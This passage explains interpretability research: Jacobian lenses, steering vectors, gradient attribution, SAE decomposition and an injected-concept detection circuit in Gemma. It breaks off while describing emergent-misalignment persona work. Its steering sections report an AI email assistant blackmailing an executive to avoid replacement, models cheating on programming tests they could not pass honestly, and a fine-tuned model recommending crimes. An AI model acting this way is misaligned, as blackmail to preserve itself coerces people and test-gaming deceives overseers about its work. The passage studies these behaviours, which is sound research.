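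If many parts of the model read the concept from the J-space, the same swap should also work for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the capital, the language and the continent to the correct ones for China. A direction that only made the model say "China" wouldn't do this. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst. Swaps failed more often when the original concept had been weak in the lens, possibly because the model was using a representation the lens doesn't capture.

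### When the model doesn't use what the lens finds

A word can appear in the lens without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the positions of the question. The model then said French when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, although "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about as often in this task as in the others. So a readout is closer to a probe than to attribution, and only the swap shows whether the model uses the word.

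Conversely, the model can use a quantity that the lens misses entirely. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke lines at about the right length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change the line breaks.

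In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed much of the J-space at once. At each position, across a range of layers, they removed the activation's components along its ten most active J-lens vectors. They kept the components for any word among the model's top ten outputs so that they wouldn't delete the answer itself. In the version covering the most layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

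The effect varied widely across fourteen tasks. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammaticality judgements and extracting answers from a passage. It fell well below that of the unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on summarising, translating, completing analogies, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. There is also a simpler difference between the tasks, since the unaffected ones mostly let the model choose or copy an answer, while the affected ones require it to produce new text. Removing word-related directions could make producing text harder without affecting reasoning. However, the model coped much better with school maths problems when it wrote out its steps, which takes more new text but less internal calculation than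 answering directly. This result favours the original interpretation.

### The comparison with a global workspace

The paper's title refers to a theory in neuroscience that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it from a shared, limited "workspace". Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function but lacks the brain's feedback loops. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that none of the results show whether Claude is conscious or feels anything.

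### Why does averaging work?

An average of many different matrices needn't behave like any one of them, so it isn't obvious why J_ℓ should give sensible words. In August, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offered an explanation. If f is a smooth function that gives the average future output for an activation h, and h follows a Gaussian distribution, then

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

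The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h. On this view, the J-lens estimates the model's future final-layer states. The estimate gets worse if the activations aren't Gaussian or f is strongly curved. Yan and colleagues measured larger errors in the early layers of Qwen3-8B, an open model, which might explain why readouts from those layers make little sense.

Their derivation treats the future output as a function of one activation, but in a transformer the output also depends on activations at other positions, which are correlated with the first. Guo and colleagues identified this omitted-variable problem in probes. It can make the average gradient differ from the best linear prediction even when the activations are Gaussian.

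Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' squared size. Many of these pairs link a position to its own output, while others involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, many others. They rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and counted the places in the grid of layers and positions where a known intermediate concept reached the top ten words:

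| Pairs used to build the lens | Average count over six tasks | Count on multi-step prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 |

Filtering helped on average but not on multi-step prompts. Links to later positions were more useful there, and a lens built only from these links did slightly better than the full lens.

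In October, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, rejected the Gaussian assumption, because transformer activations contain extreme outliers. They instead ask which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1,

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the change that v causes in the final layer. The other two factors range from 0 to 1 and measure how well those changes line up across later positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). If v causes changes of size 3 in opposite directions in two contexts, a is 3, ρ_c is 0 and the product is 0. A direction that causes the same change of size 1 in both contexts has a product of 1. The lens therefore favours large effects that are consistent across contexts.

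The J-space's large effects are consistent with how little variance it explains, because none of the three factors depends on how much a direction normally varies. Gurnee and colleagues also report that MLP layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and take this as evidence of broadcasting. The formula suggests a less striking explanation, since a lens that favours directions with large effects on the final layer would tend to select directions that later layers amplify.

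The formula follows from the definitions of its factors, but Ostrow and colleagues tested its predictions only on toy problems. They trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences generated by hidden variables, and varied how long each variable persisted, how it changed over time and how much its effect depended on context. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. Their version of the lens leaves out a position's effect on its own output, which Yan and colleagues found to be an important part of the average.

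### Open models and repeated layers

Anthropic released code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reproduced the original experiments on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, then applied them to two models that use the same layers repeatedly. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 has a four-layer core that was run 16 times in these tests.

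Both models had readable concepts that interventions could change, but the usual lens missed many of them. In Ouro, a lens aimed at the final output showed only punctuation during the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful words from the second loop onwards. Wang and Reid traced the problem using a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". "Italy" was present in the middle of both the second and third loops, but the average Jacobian between them lost it, because the model converts its state into a form close to output words at the end of each loop and then encodes it again.

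An unreadable result can therefore be a failure of the lens. In Claude, the J-lens finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether those layers lack the kind of content the lens looks for or the lens fails to read it. They also found a change at the same depth without using the lens. When they blended the input embeddings of two countries, early activations followed the proportions of the mixture, but from about layer 38 the activations switched sharply to one country or the other. This suggests that the boundary is real, though earlier layers could still hold concepts in another form.

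Not every result carried over to the repeated-layer models. In 98% of cases, Huginn's answers followed swaps of concepts it had computed itself, but it never named a concept that Wang and Reid injected (0 of 97 trials).

### What a list of single words leaves out

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly show a concept that takes several tokens. "Photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot", and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to put together. On 126 multi-step prompts, the lens was good at finding single-token intermediate concepts but did much worse as the words got longer.

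Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of passages that lead up to it, then adjusted the result to separate it from the other words. The template lens worked about equally well for short and long words. Replacing its vector for "Tchaikovsky" with its vector for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the names' first tokens didn't change the answer this way. But the template lens relies on correlations instead of gradients, and like the tuned lens it sometimes gives the final answer too early.

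A larger vocabulary wouldn't show how the concepts relate. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which is the animal, which is the question and which is the answer. Some readouts also make no sense to the researchers, who can't tell whether they are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content the researchers don't recognise.

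## How do gradient attributions compare with steering vectors?

The concept swaps in the J-lens experiments were a form of steering that used directions computed from averaged gradients. Researchers usually make steering vectors without gradients, but they can still use a gradient to score one, because the score is the rate at which the output metric changes as the steering strength increases from zero.

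### What a gradient predicts about steering

Steering adds αv to an activation h. As with the direction of an SAE feature, the chain rule gives the rate at which the output metric M starts to change:

dM/dα = v · ∂M/∂h, at α = 0

If researchers add the vector v at several token positions, the rate is the sum of the dot products at those positions. Multiplying the rate by α gives the predicted effect of steering with strength α. This prediction is the attribution patching score with αv in place of the difference between two prompts' activations.

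The prediction is reliable only for weak steering. Let two directions, u and w, have these effects on M:

along u: 2 · tanh(α)

along w: 10 · sigmoid(α − 4), minus its value at α = 0

The effect of u rises immediately and levels off at 2. The effect of w stays small at first, rises fastest around α = 4 and levels off just below 10.

| Strength α | Predicted effect of u | Actual effect of u | Predicted effect of w | Actual effect of w |
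|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 16 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 9.6 |

At strength 8, the gradient predicts an effect that is eight times too large for u and about seven times too small for w, so it ranks the two directions in the wrong order. This fits Guo and colleagues' measurements on SAE features, where attribution was much less accurate for strong steering. Strong steering therefore gives information the gradient lacks about how M behaves far from the model's current activation.

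### Scoring a concept by its derivative

An early method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) used this derivative to score concepts in image classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, give the example of how much the concept "striped" matters for the class "zebra":

1. Collect photos of striped things and random photos, and record the network's activations at one layer.
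2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector v is the unit vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary.
3. For each zebra photo, calculate the dot product of v with the gradient of the zebra logit.
4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which this number is positive.

Any set of photos, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photos, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed the concept "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras at one layer.

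TCAV was also tested in a small experiment on four networks whose behaviour could be checked. The networks were trained on captioned photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and each network's training captions were wrong at a different rate. Accuracy on photos without captions then showed how much each network relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, both the reliance on the picture and its TCAV score rose as the captions were more often wrong. When 50 people looked at saliency maps from two of the networks, they identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

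The TCAV score ignores the size of the derivative. A concept with a derivative of 0.01 on every photo scores 1, while a concept with a derivative of 5 on 90% of the photos and −0.1 on the rest scores 0.9. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the derivatives instead. Both versions measure how sensitive the logit is to the concept, rather than how much the concept contributed to it. A photo of a zebra behind a bush could have a positive derivative for "striped" even if no stripes are visible, because adding stripes would raise the zebra logit.

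### Can change the output, or did change it?

To estimate how much a direction contributed on a particular prompt, we also need to know how far the prompt moved the activation along it. If v has length 1, then

contribution ≈ ((h − h_corr) · v) × (v · ∂M/∂h)

where h_corr is the activation on the comparison prompt. Steering replaces the first factor with a number that the researcher chooses. If M has a constant slope of 2 along v, adding 3v raises M by 6. But if the activation is equally far along v on both prompts, the direction contributed nothing to the difference in their outputs. Steering shows that a direction can change the model's behaviour, and attribution estimates whether it did so on an actual prompt.

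Subtracting v is also inconclusive, because subtracting too much removes what the prompt added and also pushes the activation in the opposite direction. The negative multiples of the Texas features have the same problem.

Adding a large steering vector can also create activations that never occur on real text. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) warns that adding a feature's direction may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. The model's response to such a state may reveal little about how it normally works. Attribution patching avoids artificial activations because it compares activations from two real prompts, but its linear estimate can miss how the output changes between them.

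Steering experiments can measure a wider range of outcomes than attribution, which needs a differentiable metric, usually a logit difference at one position. For example, a steering experiment can count how often a model cheats over hundreds of long answers, even though the cheating involves many sampled tokens and a person or another model has to recognise it.

### Why a direction that separates prompts may not steer well

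Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, describe a common recipe for contrastive steering vectors. Each multiple-choice question appears twice, once followed by the answer that shows the desired behaviour and once by the answer that doesn't. The researcher records the residual stream at the answer's letter and averages the differences:

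v = average over questions of (h_desired − h_other)

The recipe assigns the letters A and B at random so that the vector doesn't simply encode the letter. But v still includes everything else that consistently differs between the two sets, whether or not later layers use it.

In a two-dimensional example, the two sets differ by 4 on average along the first axis and by 1 along the second, but M depends only on the second axis, with a slope of 3. A step of length 1 along the second axis raises M by 3, while a step of the same length along the difference in means, (4, 1), raises it by only 0.73.

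A linear classifier's direction can be even worse for steering, because it gives more weight to differences that are large relative to the variation within each set. If the variance within each set is 0.25 along the first axis and 4 along the second, and the values follow normal distributions, the best classifier has the direction (4/0.25, 1/4), or (16, 0.25). A step of length 1 along it raises M by 0.05, the smallest increase of the three directions, even though it separates the sets best.

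Following the gradient instead changes the output fastest, but the gradient's direction may have nothing to do with the concept. Kim and colleagues used a single gradient-based change to the pixels to make a network classify an image of random noise as a zebra with 100% confidence. The TCAV scores for these images had a different pattern from those for real zebras. A direction's large effect on the output therefore doesn't show that it represents the concept it is labeled with.

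### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering separately in *AXBENCH*. They took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE features for each of two layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote examples of each concept, and methods that needed training data got 144 labelled examples per concept.

In the detection test, each method scored passages for the presence of a concept. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. In the steering test, the model followed ordinary instructions while each method was used to try to bring the concept into its answers. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept's presence, relevance and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if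 any one of them is low. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept and the other half to test it.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT, the best variant) | – | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
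| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked better than any steering vector. The linear probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the difference in means, as in the two-dimensional example. Similarly, the two SAE rows show that using labelled examples to choose a feature greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering.

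Detection was also fairly easy on this data. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, probably because the model that wrote the examples used predictable vocabulary. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a method found the studied model's own representation of a concept.

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, uses gradient descent to learn one direction that both detects the concept and makes the desired answers more likely. A method that optimised a vector only for its effect on the answers had the lowest steering score of all, 0.026. Wu and colleagues didn't restrict the length of that method's vectors, because they found it hard to steer with when they did.

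The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs. Automatic labelling often gives a feature a narrow, word-level description, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result. They also chose features by label or activity rather than by effect on the output. The feature-selection studies discussed earlier found that choosing features by gradient makes steering stronger, though not always more precise.

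AxBench includes two gradient methods, input times gradient and integrated gradients, which scored 0.246 and 0.426 on detection. Wu and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the activations and used these methods to attribute its decisions to individual tokens. They didn't use either method for steering. The scores therefore don't count against attribution as a way to explain a language model's output.

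### Decomposing a steering vector with an SAE

Mayne and colleagues explain why running a steering vector through an SAE can give a misleading picture of which features it contains, even though the vector has the same number of entries as an activation. They used a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B, made from 340 pairs of prompts.

An SAE's encoder includes a constant for each feature, fitted to full activations. Steering vectors are much shorter than full activations, so the constants dominate when the encoder is given a steering vector. Mayne and colleagues demonstrated this by encoding a vector of zeros, which contains no features. The same feature was strongest for both vectors, with an activation of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zero vector, and most of the other top features were also the same.

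Lengthening the steering vector doesn't fix this. Ordinary activations have a large component that is present on almost any prompt, and the constants cancel it. Subtracting one activation from another removes this component, so the constants are no longer balanced by it, and they switch on features that the vector doesn't contain.

The other problem is that an SAE allows no negative feature activations. Of the features active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector should reduce them, but the SAE sets them to zero. It can also produce a false positive in their place. For example, the vector pointed away from feature 14004, which has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with feature 3517. The SAE therefore gave 3517 a positive activation, although that feature was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

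Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two activations in each pair separately and then subtracting the results. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. If Δfᵢ is the average difference in feature i, dᵢ is its direction and Δε is the average difference in the reconstruction error, then

v = Δf₁d₁ + Δf₂d₂ + … + Δε

Taking the dot product with the gradient on the prompt to be steered gives

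v · ∂M/∂h = Δf₁(d₁ · ∂M/∂h) + Δf₂(d₂ · ∂M/∂h) + … + Δε · ∂M/∂h

Each term has the same form as a feature's attribution score. The predicted effect of weak steering is therefore the sum of the scores of the features that distinguish the two sets of prompts, plus a score for the error. The equation is exact for any SAE, but it explains little if the error term is large. This error can come from encoding either of the two activations.

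### Effects on other behaviour

Anthropic's feature-steering study also measured side effects, using 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. The usable range of steering factors was roughly the same for all the features, from −5 to 5. Outside that range, accuracy on general knowledge questions fell sharply.

Even inside this range, some features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Raising the factor for a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points for a feature about immigration itself. Like the AI-disclaimer features in Qwen and Gemma, these features had labels based on the texts that activate them, not on their effects.

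These figures are limited because Anthropic estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples and steered the question as well as the answer, which could have changed how the model processed the question. In a small comparison, prompting had side effects similar to those of feature steering. Two features for neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested, so broad effects can also be useful.

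Gradients could help predict such side effects before anyone steers the model. If M₂ measures a behaviour that should stay the same, weak steering changes M₂ by about α(v · ∂M₂/∂h), which takes one backward pass per metric and prompt to compute. But this works only for metrics that someone has thought to define, and the linear estimate may fail at the steering strengths people use in practice.

### Building steering vectors from attributions

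Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use attribution to construct the steering vector itself. Their method, GrAInS, attributes the output to input tokens rather than to internal variables:

1. Take a prompt with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. The metric is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the other.
2. Use integrated gradients to find the three tokens that most favour the preferred answer and the three that most favour the other.
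3. Mask each group separately, and record how the activation at the last token changes in every layer.
4. For each group and layer, find the main direction of these changes over 50 examples. Subtract the second group's direction from the first's to get the steering vector.
5. Add this vector during generation, then rescale the activation to its original length.

The attributions identified tokens that affect the model's preference. Masking the tokens that favoured the dispreferred answer increased the model's preference for the right one, and masking those that favoured the right answer reduced it. This table compares the attribution-based vectors in Llama-3.1-8B with two steering methods that don't use attribution: CAA (contrastive activation addition), the averaging method described by Mayne and colleagues, and ICV (in-context vectors). MMLU tests general knowledge, which steering should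 leave unchanged.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2% | 51.2% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| ICV | 39.7% | 59.1% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| CAA | 44.6% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 51.5% |
| GrAInS | 47.4% | 61.0% | 70.9% | 69.2% |

GrAInS improved on CAA by two to three points on the first two tests and by less than two on FaithEval. Its advantage on MMLU was larger but may have little to do with gradients. ICV preserved MMLU accuracy equally well, and Nguyen and colleagues cite the work behind ICV to explain why rescaling helps. The results show that attribution can help build a good steering vector, but not that the vector follows a path the model uses on ordinary prompts.

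### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, measured directions on ordinary text and then steered with them. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word. They computed each emotion's direction by averaging the activations over its stories and subtracting the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of differences unrelated to emotion.

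To check that the vectors respond to meaning, Sofroniew and colleagues used prompts that differed only in a number. When a user reported taking a larger, more dangerous dose of Tylenol, the "afraid" vector was more active just before the model's reply. They stress that these results concern representations of emotion and don't show that the model feels anything.

The model then chose between the two activities in every ordered pair from a list of 64, and its choices were used to calculate a preference rating for each activity. Activation of the "blissful" direction on an activity's tokens correlated with the rating at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" direction correlated at −0.74. These correlations could arise even if the model ignored both directions when choosing.

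To test this possibility, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the tokens of half the activities with one vector at a time and left the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the more positively an emotion had originally correlated with preference, the more steering with its vector tended to raise ratings (r = 0.85).

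This agreement is stronger than Guo and colleagues' results for SAE features would suggest. However, emotion vectors vary mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, so the 35 vectors are not independent tests. If one direction for pleasantness affects the choice, every vector that contains some of it will fit the pattern. The steering was also strong, since each added vector was half as long as a typical activation.

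Sofroniew and colleagues ran a similar test on blackmail. The model played an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs over a set of such scenarios. Sofroniew and colleagues report a rate of 72% when they added the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05, and 0% when they subtracted it. Subtracting the "calm" vector gave 66%, and adding it gave 0%.

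A strength of 0.05 means the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation. This may still be a large change along one direction. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, for example, an activation's component along a random direction is typically only about 1.4% of the activation's length.

Anger had a less regular effect. The blackmail rate peaked at a strength of around 0.025 and then fell. At 0.1, the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. Extrapolating from the derivative at zero would predict more blackmail with more anger, not this change of behaviour.

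In their reward-hacking experiments, Sofroniew and colleagues both measured and steered the "desperate" vector on programming tasks whose tests the model couldn't pass honestly. In one transcript, the vector became more active as attempts failed and less active once a workaround passed the tests. Over seven tasks, changing the steering strength from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. On one task, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text.

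Together, these results make it plausible that the direction influences cheating in ordinary runs, but they don't measure how much. To estimate that, one could choose a point where the model commits to a workaround and use the logit difference between cheating and stopping as the metric. The estimate would be the gradient along the "desperate" vector multiplied by how much the activation along that vector has naturally risen since the first attempt. A patch that undid only this rise would then test the estimate without pushing the model towards an opposite emotion.

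### The three methods compared

| | Sparse autoencoder | Steering vector | Gradient attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Activations from a large amount of text, and labels for the features | Usually two contrasting sets of prompts, and a way to measure behaviour | A prompt, usually a matched second prompt, and a differentiable metric |
| What it outputs | The features active in each activation | The model's behaviour at each steering strength | A signed score for each variable on the prompt |
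| Cost | High for training, low for each later use | Low for building the vector, then new runs for every prompt and strength | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts in the basic version |
| Claim it supports | The activation contains these patterns | Adding this direction can change the behaviour | This variable contributed about this much to the output on this prompt, to first order |
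| Characteristic error | Missing, split or badly labelled features, and features that the output doesn't depend on | Effects that come from unnatural activations or from directions the model wasn't using | Wrong estimates for large changes, especially with saturation or cancelling effects |

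## What was found when the methods were used together on one behaviour?

Sparse autoencoders, steering and attribution fail in different ways, so researchers can use one to check another. Usually they use one method to pick a small set of candidates from thousands or millions of features, and a second to test whether changing those candidates changes the behaviour. Sometimes they skip the test, and the methods' results agree only on what was active.

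### How Gemma reports an injected concept

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied a behaviour that steering produces. If someone adds a steering vector for "bread" to a model's residual stream and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought, it sometimes says yes and names bread. The vector pushes the output towards words about bread, so it is unsurprising that the model names bread. It is harder to explain why the model says yes, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection.

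The researchers made vectors for 500 concepts from "Tell me about {concept}" prompts, much as in the J-lens experiments. They added each vector at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma3-27B, at four times its original length. They told the model in the prompt that half the trials would contain an injection, and another language model judged 100 answers per concept.

On average, Gemma reported an injection in 38.2% of the trials that had one. The rate was 0% for 63 concepts, including silk and irony, and at least 90% for 55 concepts, including garlic and trees. Without an injection, it never reported one when the trial number in the prompt was from 1 to 10, but it reliably claimed to detect apples when the number was 30.

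Macar and colleagues tested whether some concept vectors simply push the model towards "yes". For pairs of concepts, they steered the model with the difference between the two vectors, once in each direction. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of two opposite vectors could trigger it. Both triggered it in 23.3% of pairs of well-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of poorly detected ones. At least part of the mechanism must therefore respond to a disturbance in either direction, which a linear function can't do.

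### Gates and evidence carriers

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism by replacing the output of one layer's MLP at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of layer 45's MLP had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they copied its activations from an injected run into an ordinary one. Replacing the output of a whole attention layer had little effect.

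They then used existing transcoders to look inside the MLPs. They scored each feature by its direct effect on the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No":

score = activation × d · (u_Yes − u_No)

Here d is the direction the feature writes to the residual stream, and u_Yes and u_No are the unembedding vectors of the two words. This is a form of gradient times activation that keeps only the direct path to the output and ignores the final normalisation.

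The 200 features with the most negative scores became the candidate "gates", meaning features that keep the model giving its default answer of "No". The top candidate, feature 9959 in layer 45, is active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no". In the injection task, its activation is highest when there is no injection and falls as the injected vector gets longer, whichever way the vector points. This would explain why opposite vectors can both trigger detection.

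A transcoder feature reads along one direction, so it can't produce this two-sided fall by itself. Macar and colleagues therefore searched the earlier layers for features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and that write against the direction a gate reads. They found hundreds of thousands of these features, which they call evidence carriers. Some respond to particular concepts. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to "granite". Others respond to many concepts and are normally active on interjections in informal text.

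In the proposed circuit, the injection activates evidence carriers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes". The order of the layers fits this account, since the carriers are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection, and the gates are in layers 45 to 61.

### Testing the circuit

Macar and colleagues tested each group of features in both directions on 100 of the concepts. In injected runs, they reset the features to their activations from a run without an injection. In ordinary runs, they gave the features their activations from an injected run. They call the first test ablation, but for a gate feature this means turning it back up, because the injection had suppressed it.

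| Features | How they were selected | Detection in injected runs after the reset | Detection in ordinary runs with injected activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 gates | Most negative direct scores | 39.5% → 10.1% | up to 25.1% |
| 200 "Yes" features | Most positive direct scores | no meaningful change | near zero |
| 441,000 evidence carriers | Correlations with injection strength and detection, and connections to the gates | 38.6% → 13.8% | about 10.5% |

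The results are strong evidence that the gates matter, because the score used only activations and weights, while the test measured the model's answers. Resetting the gates hardly removed the concept itself. When the researchers started the model's answer with "Yes", it named the concept correctly 46.2% of the time with the gates reset and 57.7% without the reset. Detecting an injection and identifying its content therefore depend on largely separate mechanisms.

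The evidence for the carriers is weaker. Resetting them roughly doubled the activation of the top gate for six example concepts, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Some of this increase follows from the selection method, because the researchers chose features that write against what the gate reads. Resetting 441,000 features might also nearly undo the injection, but the model could still name the concept 38.3% of the time, so much of the injected information must have survived.

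The "Yes" features are the clearest case of a ranking that failed when tested. The score used to find the gates also picked out these 200 features, which seemed to promote detection, but changing them had almost no effect. One likely reason is that the score uses a feature's activation rather than how much the injection changes it, so it can favour features that are equally active with and without the injection. This can't be the whole explanation, because Macar and colleagues report that the injection does activate some of these features.

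### Steering attribution

Macar and colleagues also developed a score that includes both the effect of the injection on a feature and the feature's effect on the output through all later layers. They call it steering attribution. If s is the strength of the injection, A_f is the activation of feature f, and M is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", the chain rule gives

dM/ds = sum over features of (∂A_f/∂s × ∂M/∂A_f) + error term

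The sum covers all the features of the residual stream at one layer, and the error term covers what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Each product in the sum is one feature's contribution to the effect of the injection.

Two invented features show why neither factor is enough alone. Suppose someone injects "bread", and a feature for recipes responds strongly but hardly affects the answer. Another feature, for the question format, strongly affects the answer but hardly responds to the injection. Next to them is a gate:

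| Feature | Response to injection | Effect on M | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Question format | 0.02 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Gate | −2 | −1 | 2.00 |

The recipe feature ranks first by response and the question feature first by effect. The gate ranks second in size on both measures, but the product of its response and effect accounts for 2.00 of the total of 2.18. This product is positive because the injection lowers the gate and the gate lowers M.

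Macar and colleagues say that the two single measures select sets of features that only partly overlap. Their example is a vector they trained to improve detection. Adding it at layer 29 raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points on 100 concepts left out of training, still with no false positives. The SAE features that responded most to this vector were for function words and delimiters. The logit lens, which lists the words a vector promotes, showed a general "yes" direction in the middle layers. Someone who used only the SAE features would describe the vector as being about grammar, while someone who used only the logit lens would describe it as being about agreement.

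A slope at a single strength can still miss a gate, because the gate's activation peaks when the strength is zero. Suppose a gate's activation is 4 − s², and each unit of it lowers M by 1. At s = 0 the gate's response is zero, so its score is zero. But by s = 2 the gate has fallen from 4 to 0 and raised M by 4. Macar and colleagues therefore integrate the product over the whole range of strengths:

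importance of f = (1/ΔM) × ∫ (∂M/∂A_f × ∂A_f/∂s) ds

This is the conductance formula with the injection strength as the path, divided by the total change in M. For each strength, it takes about as much compute as four forward passes, regardless of the number of features.

The results supported the earlier analysis. The MLP in layer 45 had a consistently strong positive score across concepts, and feature 9959 was the dominant gate in the attribution graph for "bread". This confirmation is only partly independent, although Macar and colleagues call it independent. Steering attribution and the original score use the same transcoder features and measure effects on the same two logits, so they could share a mistake. Patching is a more independent check, because it changes activations in the real model and measures how often the model's output reports an injection.

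The methods gave conflicting results about attention. Steering attribution gave attention layers 39 and 61 a strong positive score for several concepts, although replacing any one attention layer's output had hardly affected detection. Redundancy between layers could explain both results. Macar and colleagues also took the 50 heads with the largest gradient scores and trained probes on the residual stream before and after each one to predict whether a concept was one the model usually detects. Adding a head's output lowered probe accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average. This is weak evidence against the heads' involvement in detection, since a head can affect the answer without making that distinction easier to read from the residual stream. The researchers accept that the role of attention remains unclear.

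The circuit also seems to depend on training after pretraining. The pretrained version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection about as often without one (42.3%) as with one (39.5% to 41.7%), and its top gate responded much less to injection strength. When the researchers removed the direction for refusing requests from the final model, the gate still responded as usual, so it isn't just part of the refusal mechanism.

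### Finding misaligned personas by comparing two models

OpenAI's work began with a different problem, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one narrow area can make it malicious on unrelated topics. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

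Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after this training. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, or "latents", from the middle layer of GPT-4o:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and record the average activation of each feature.
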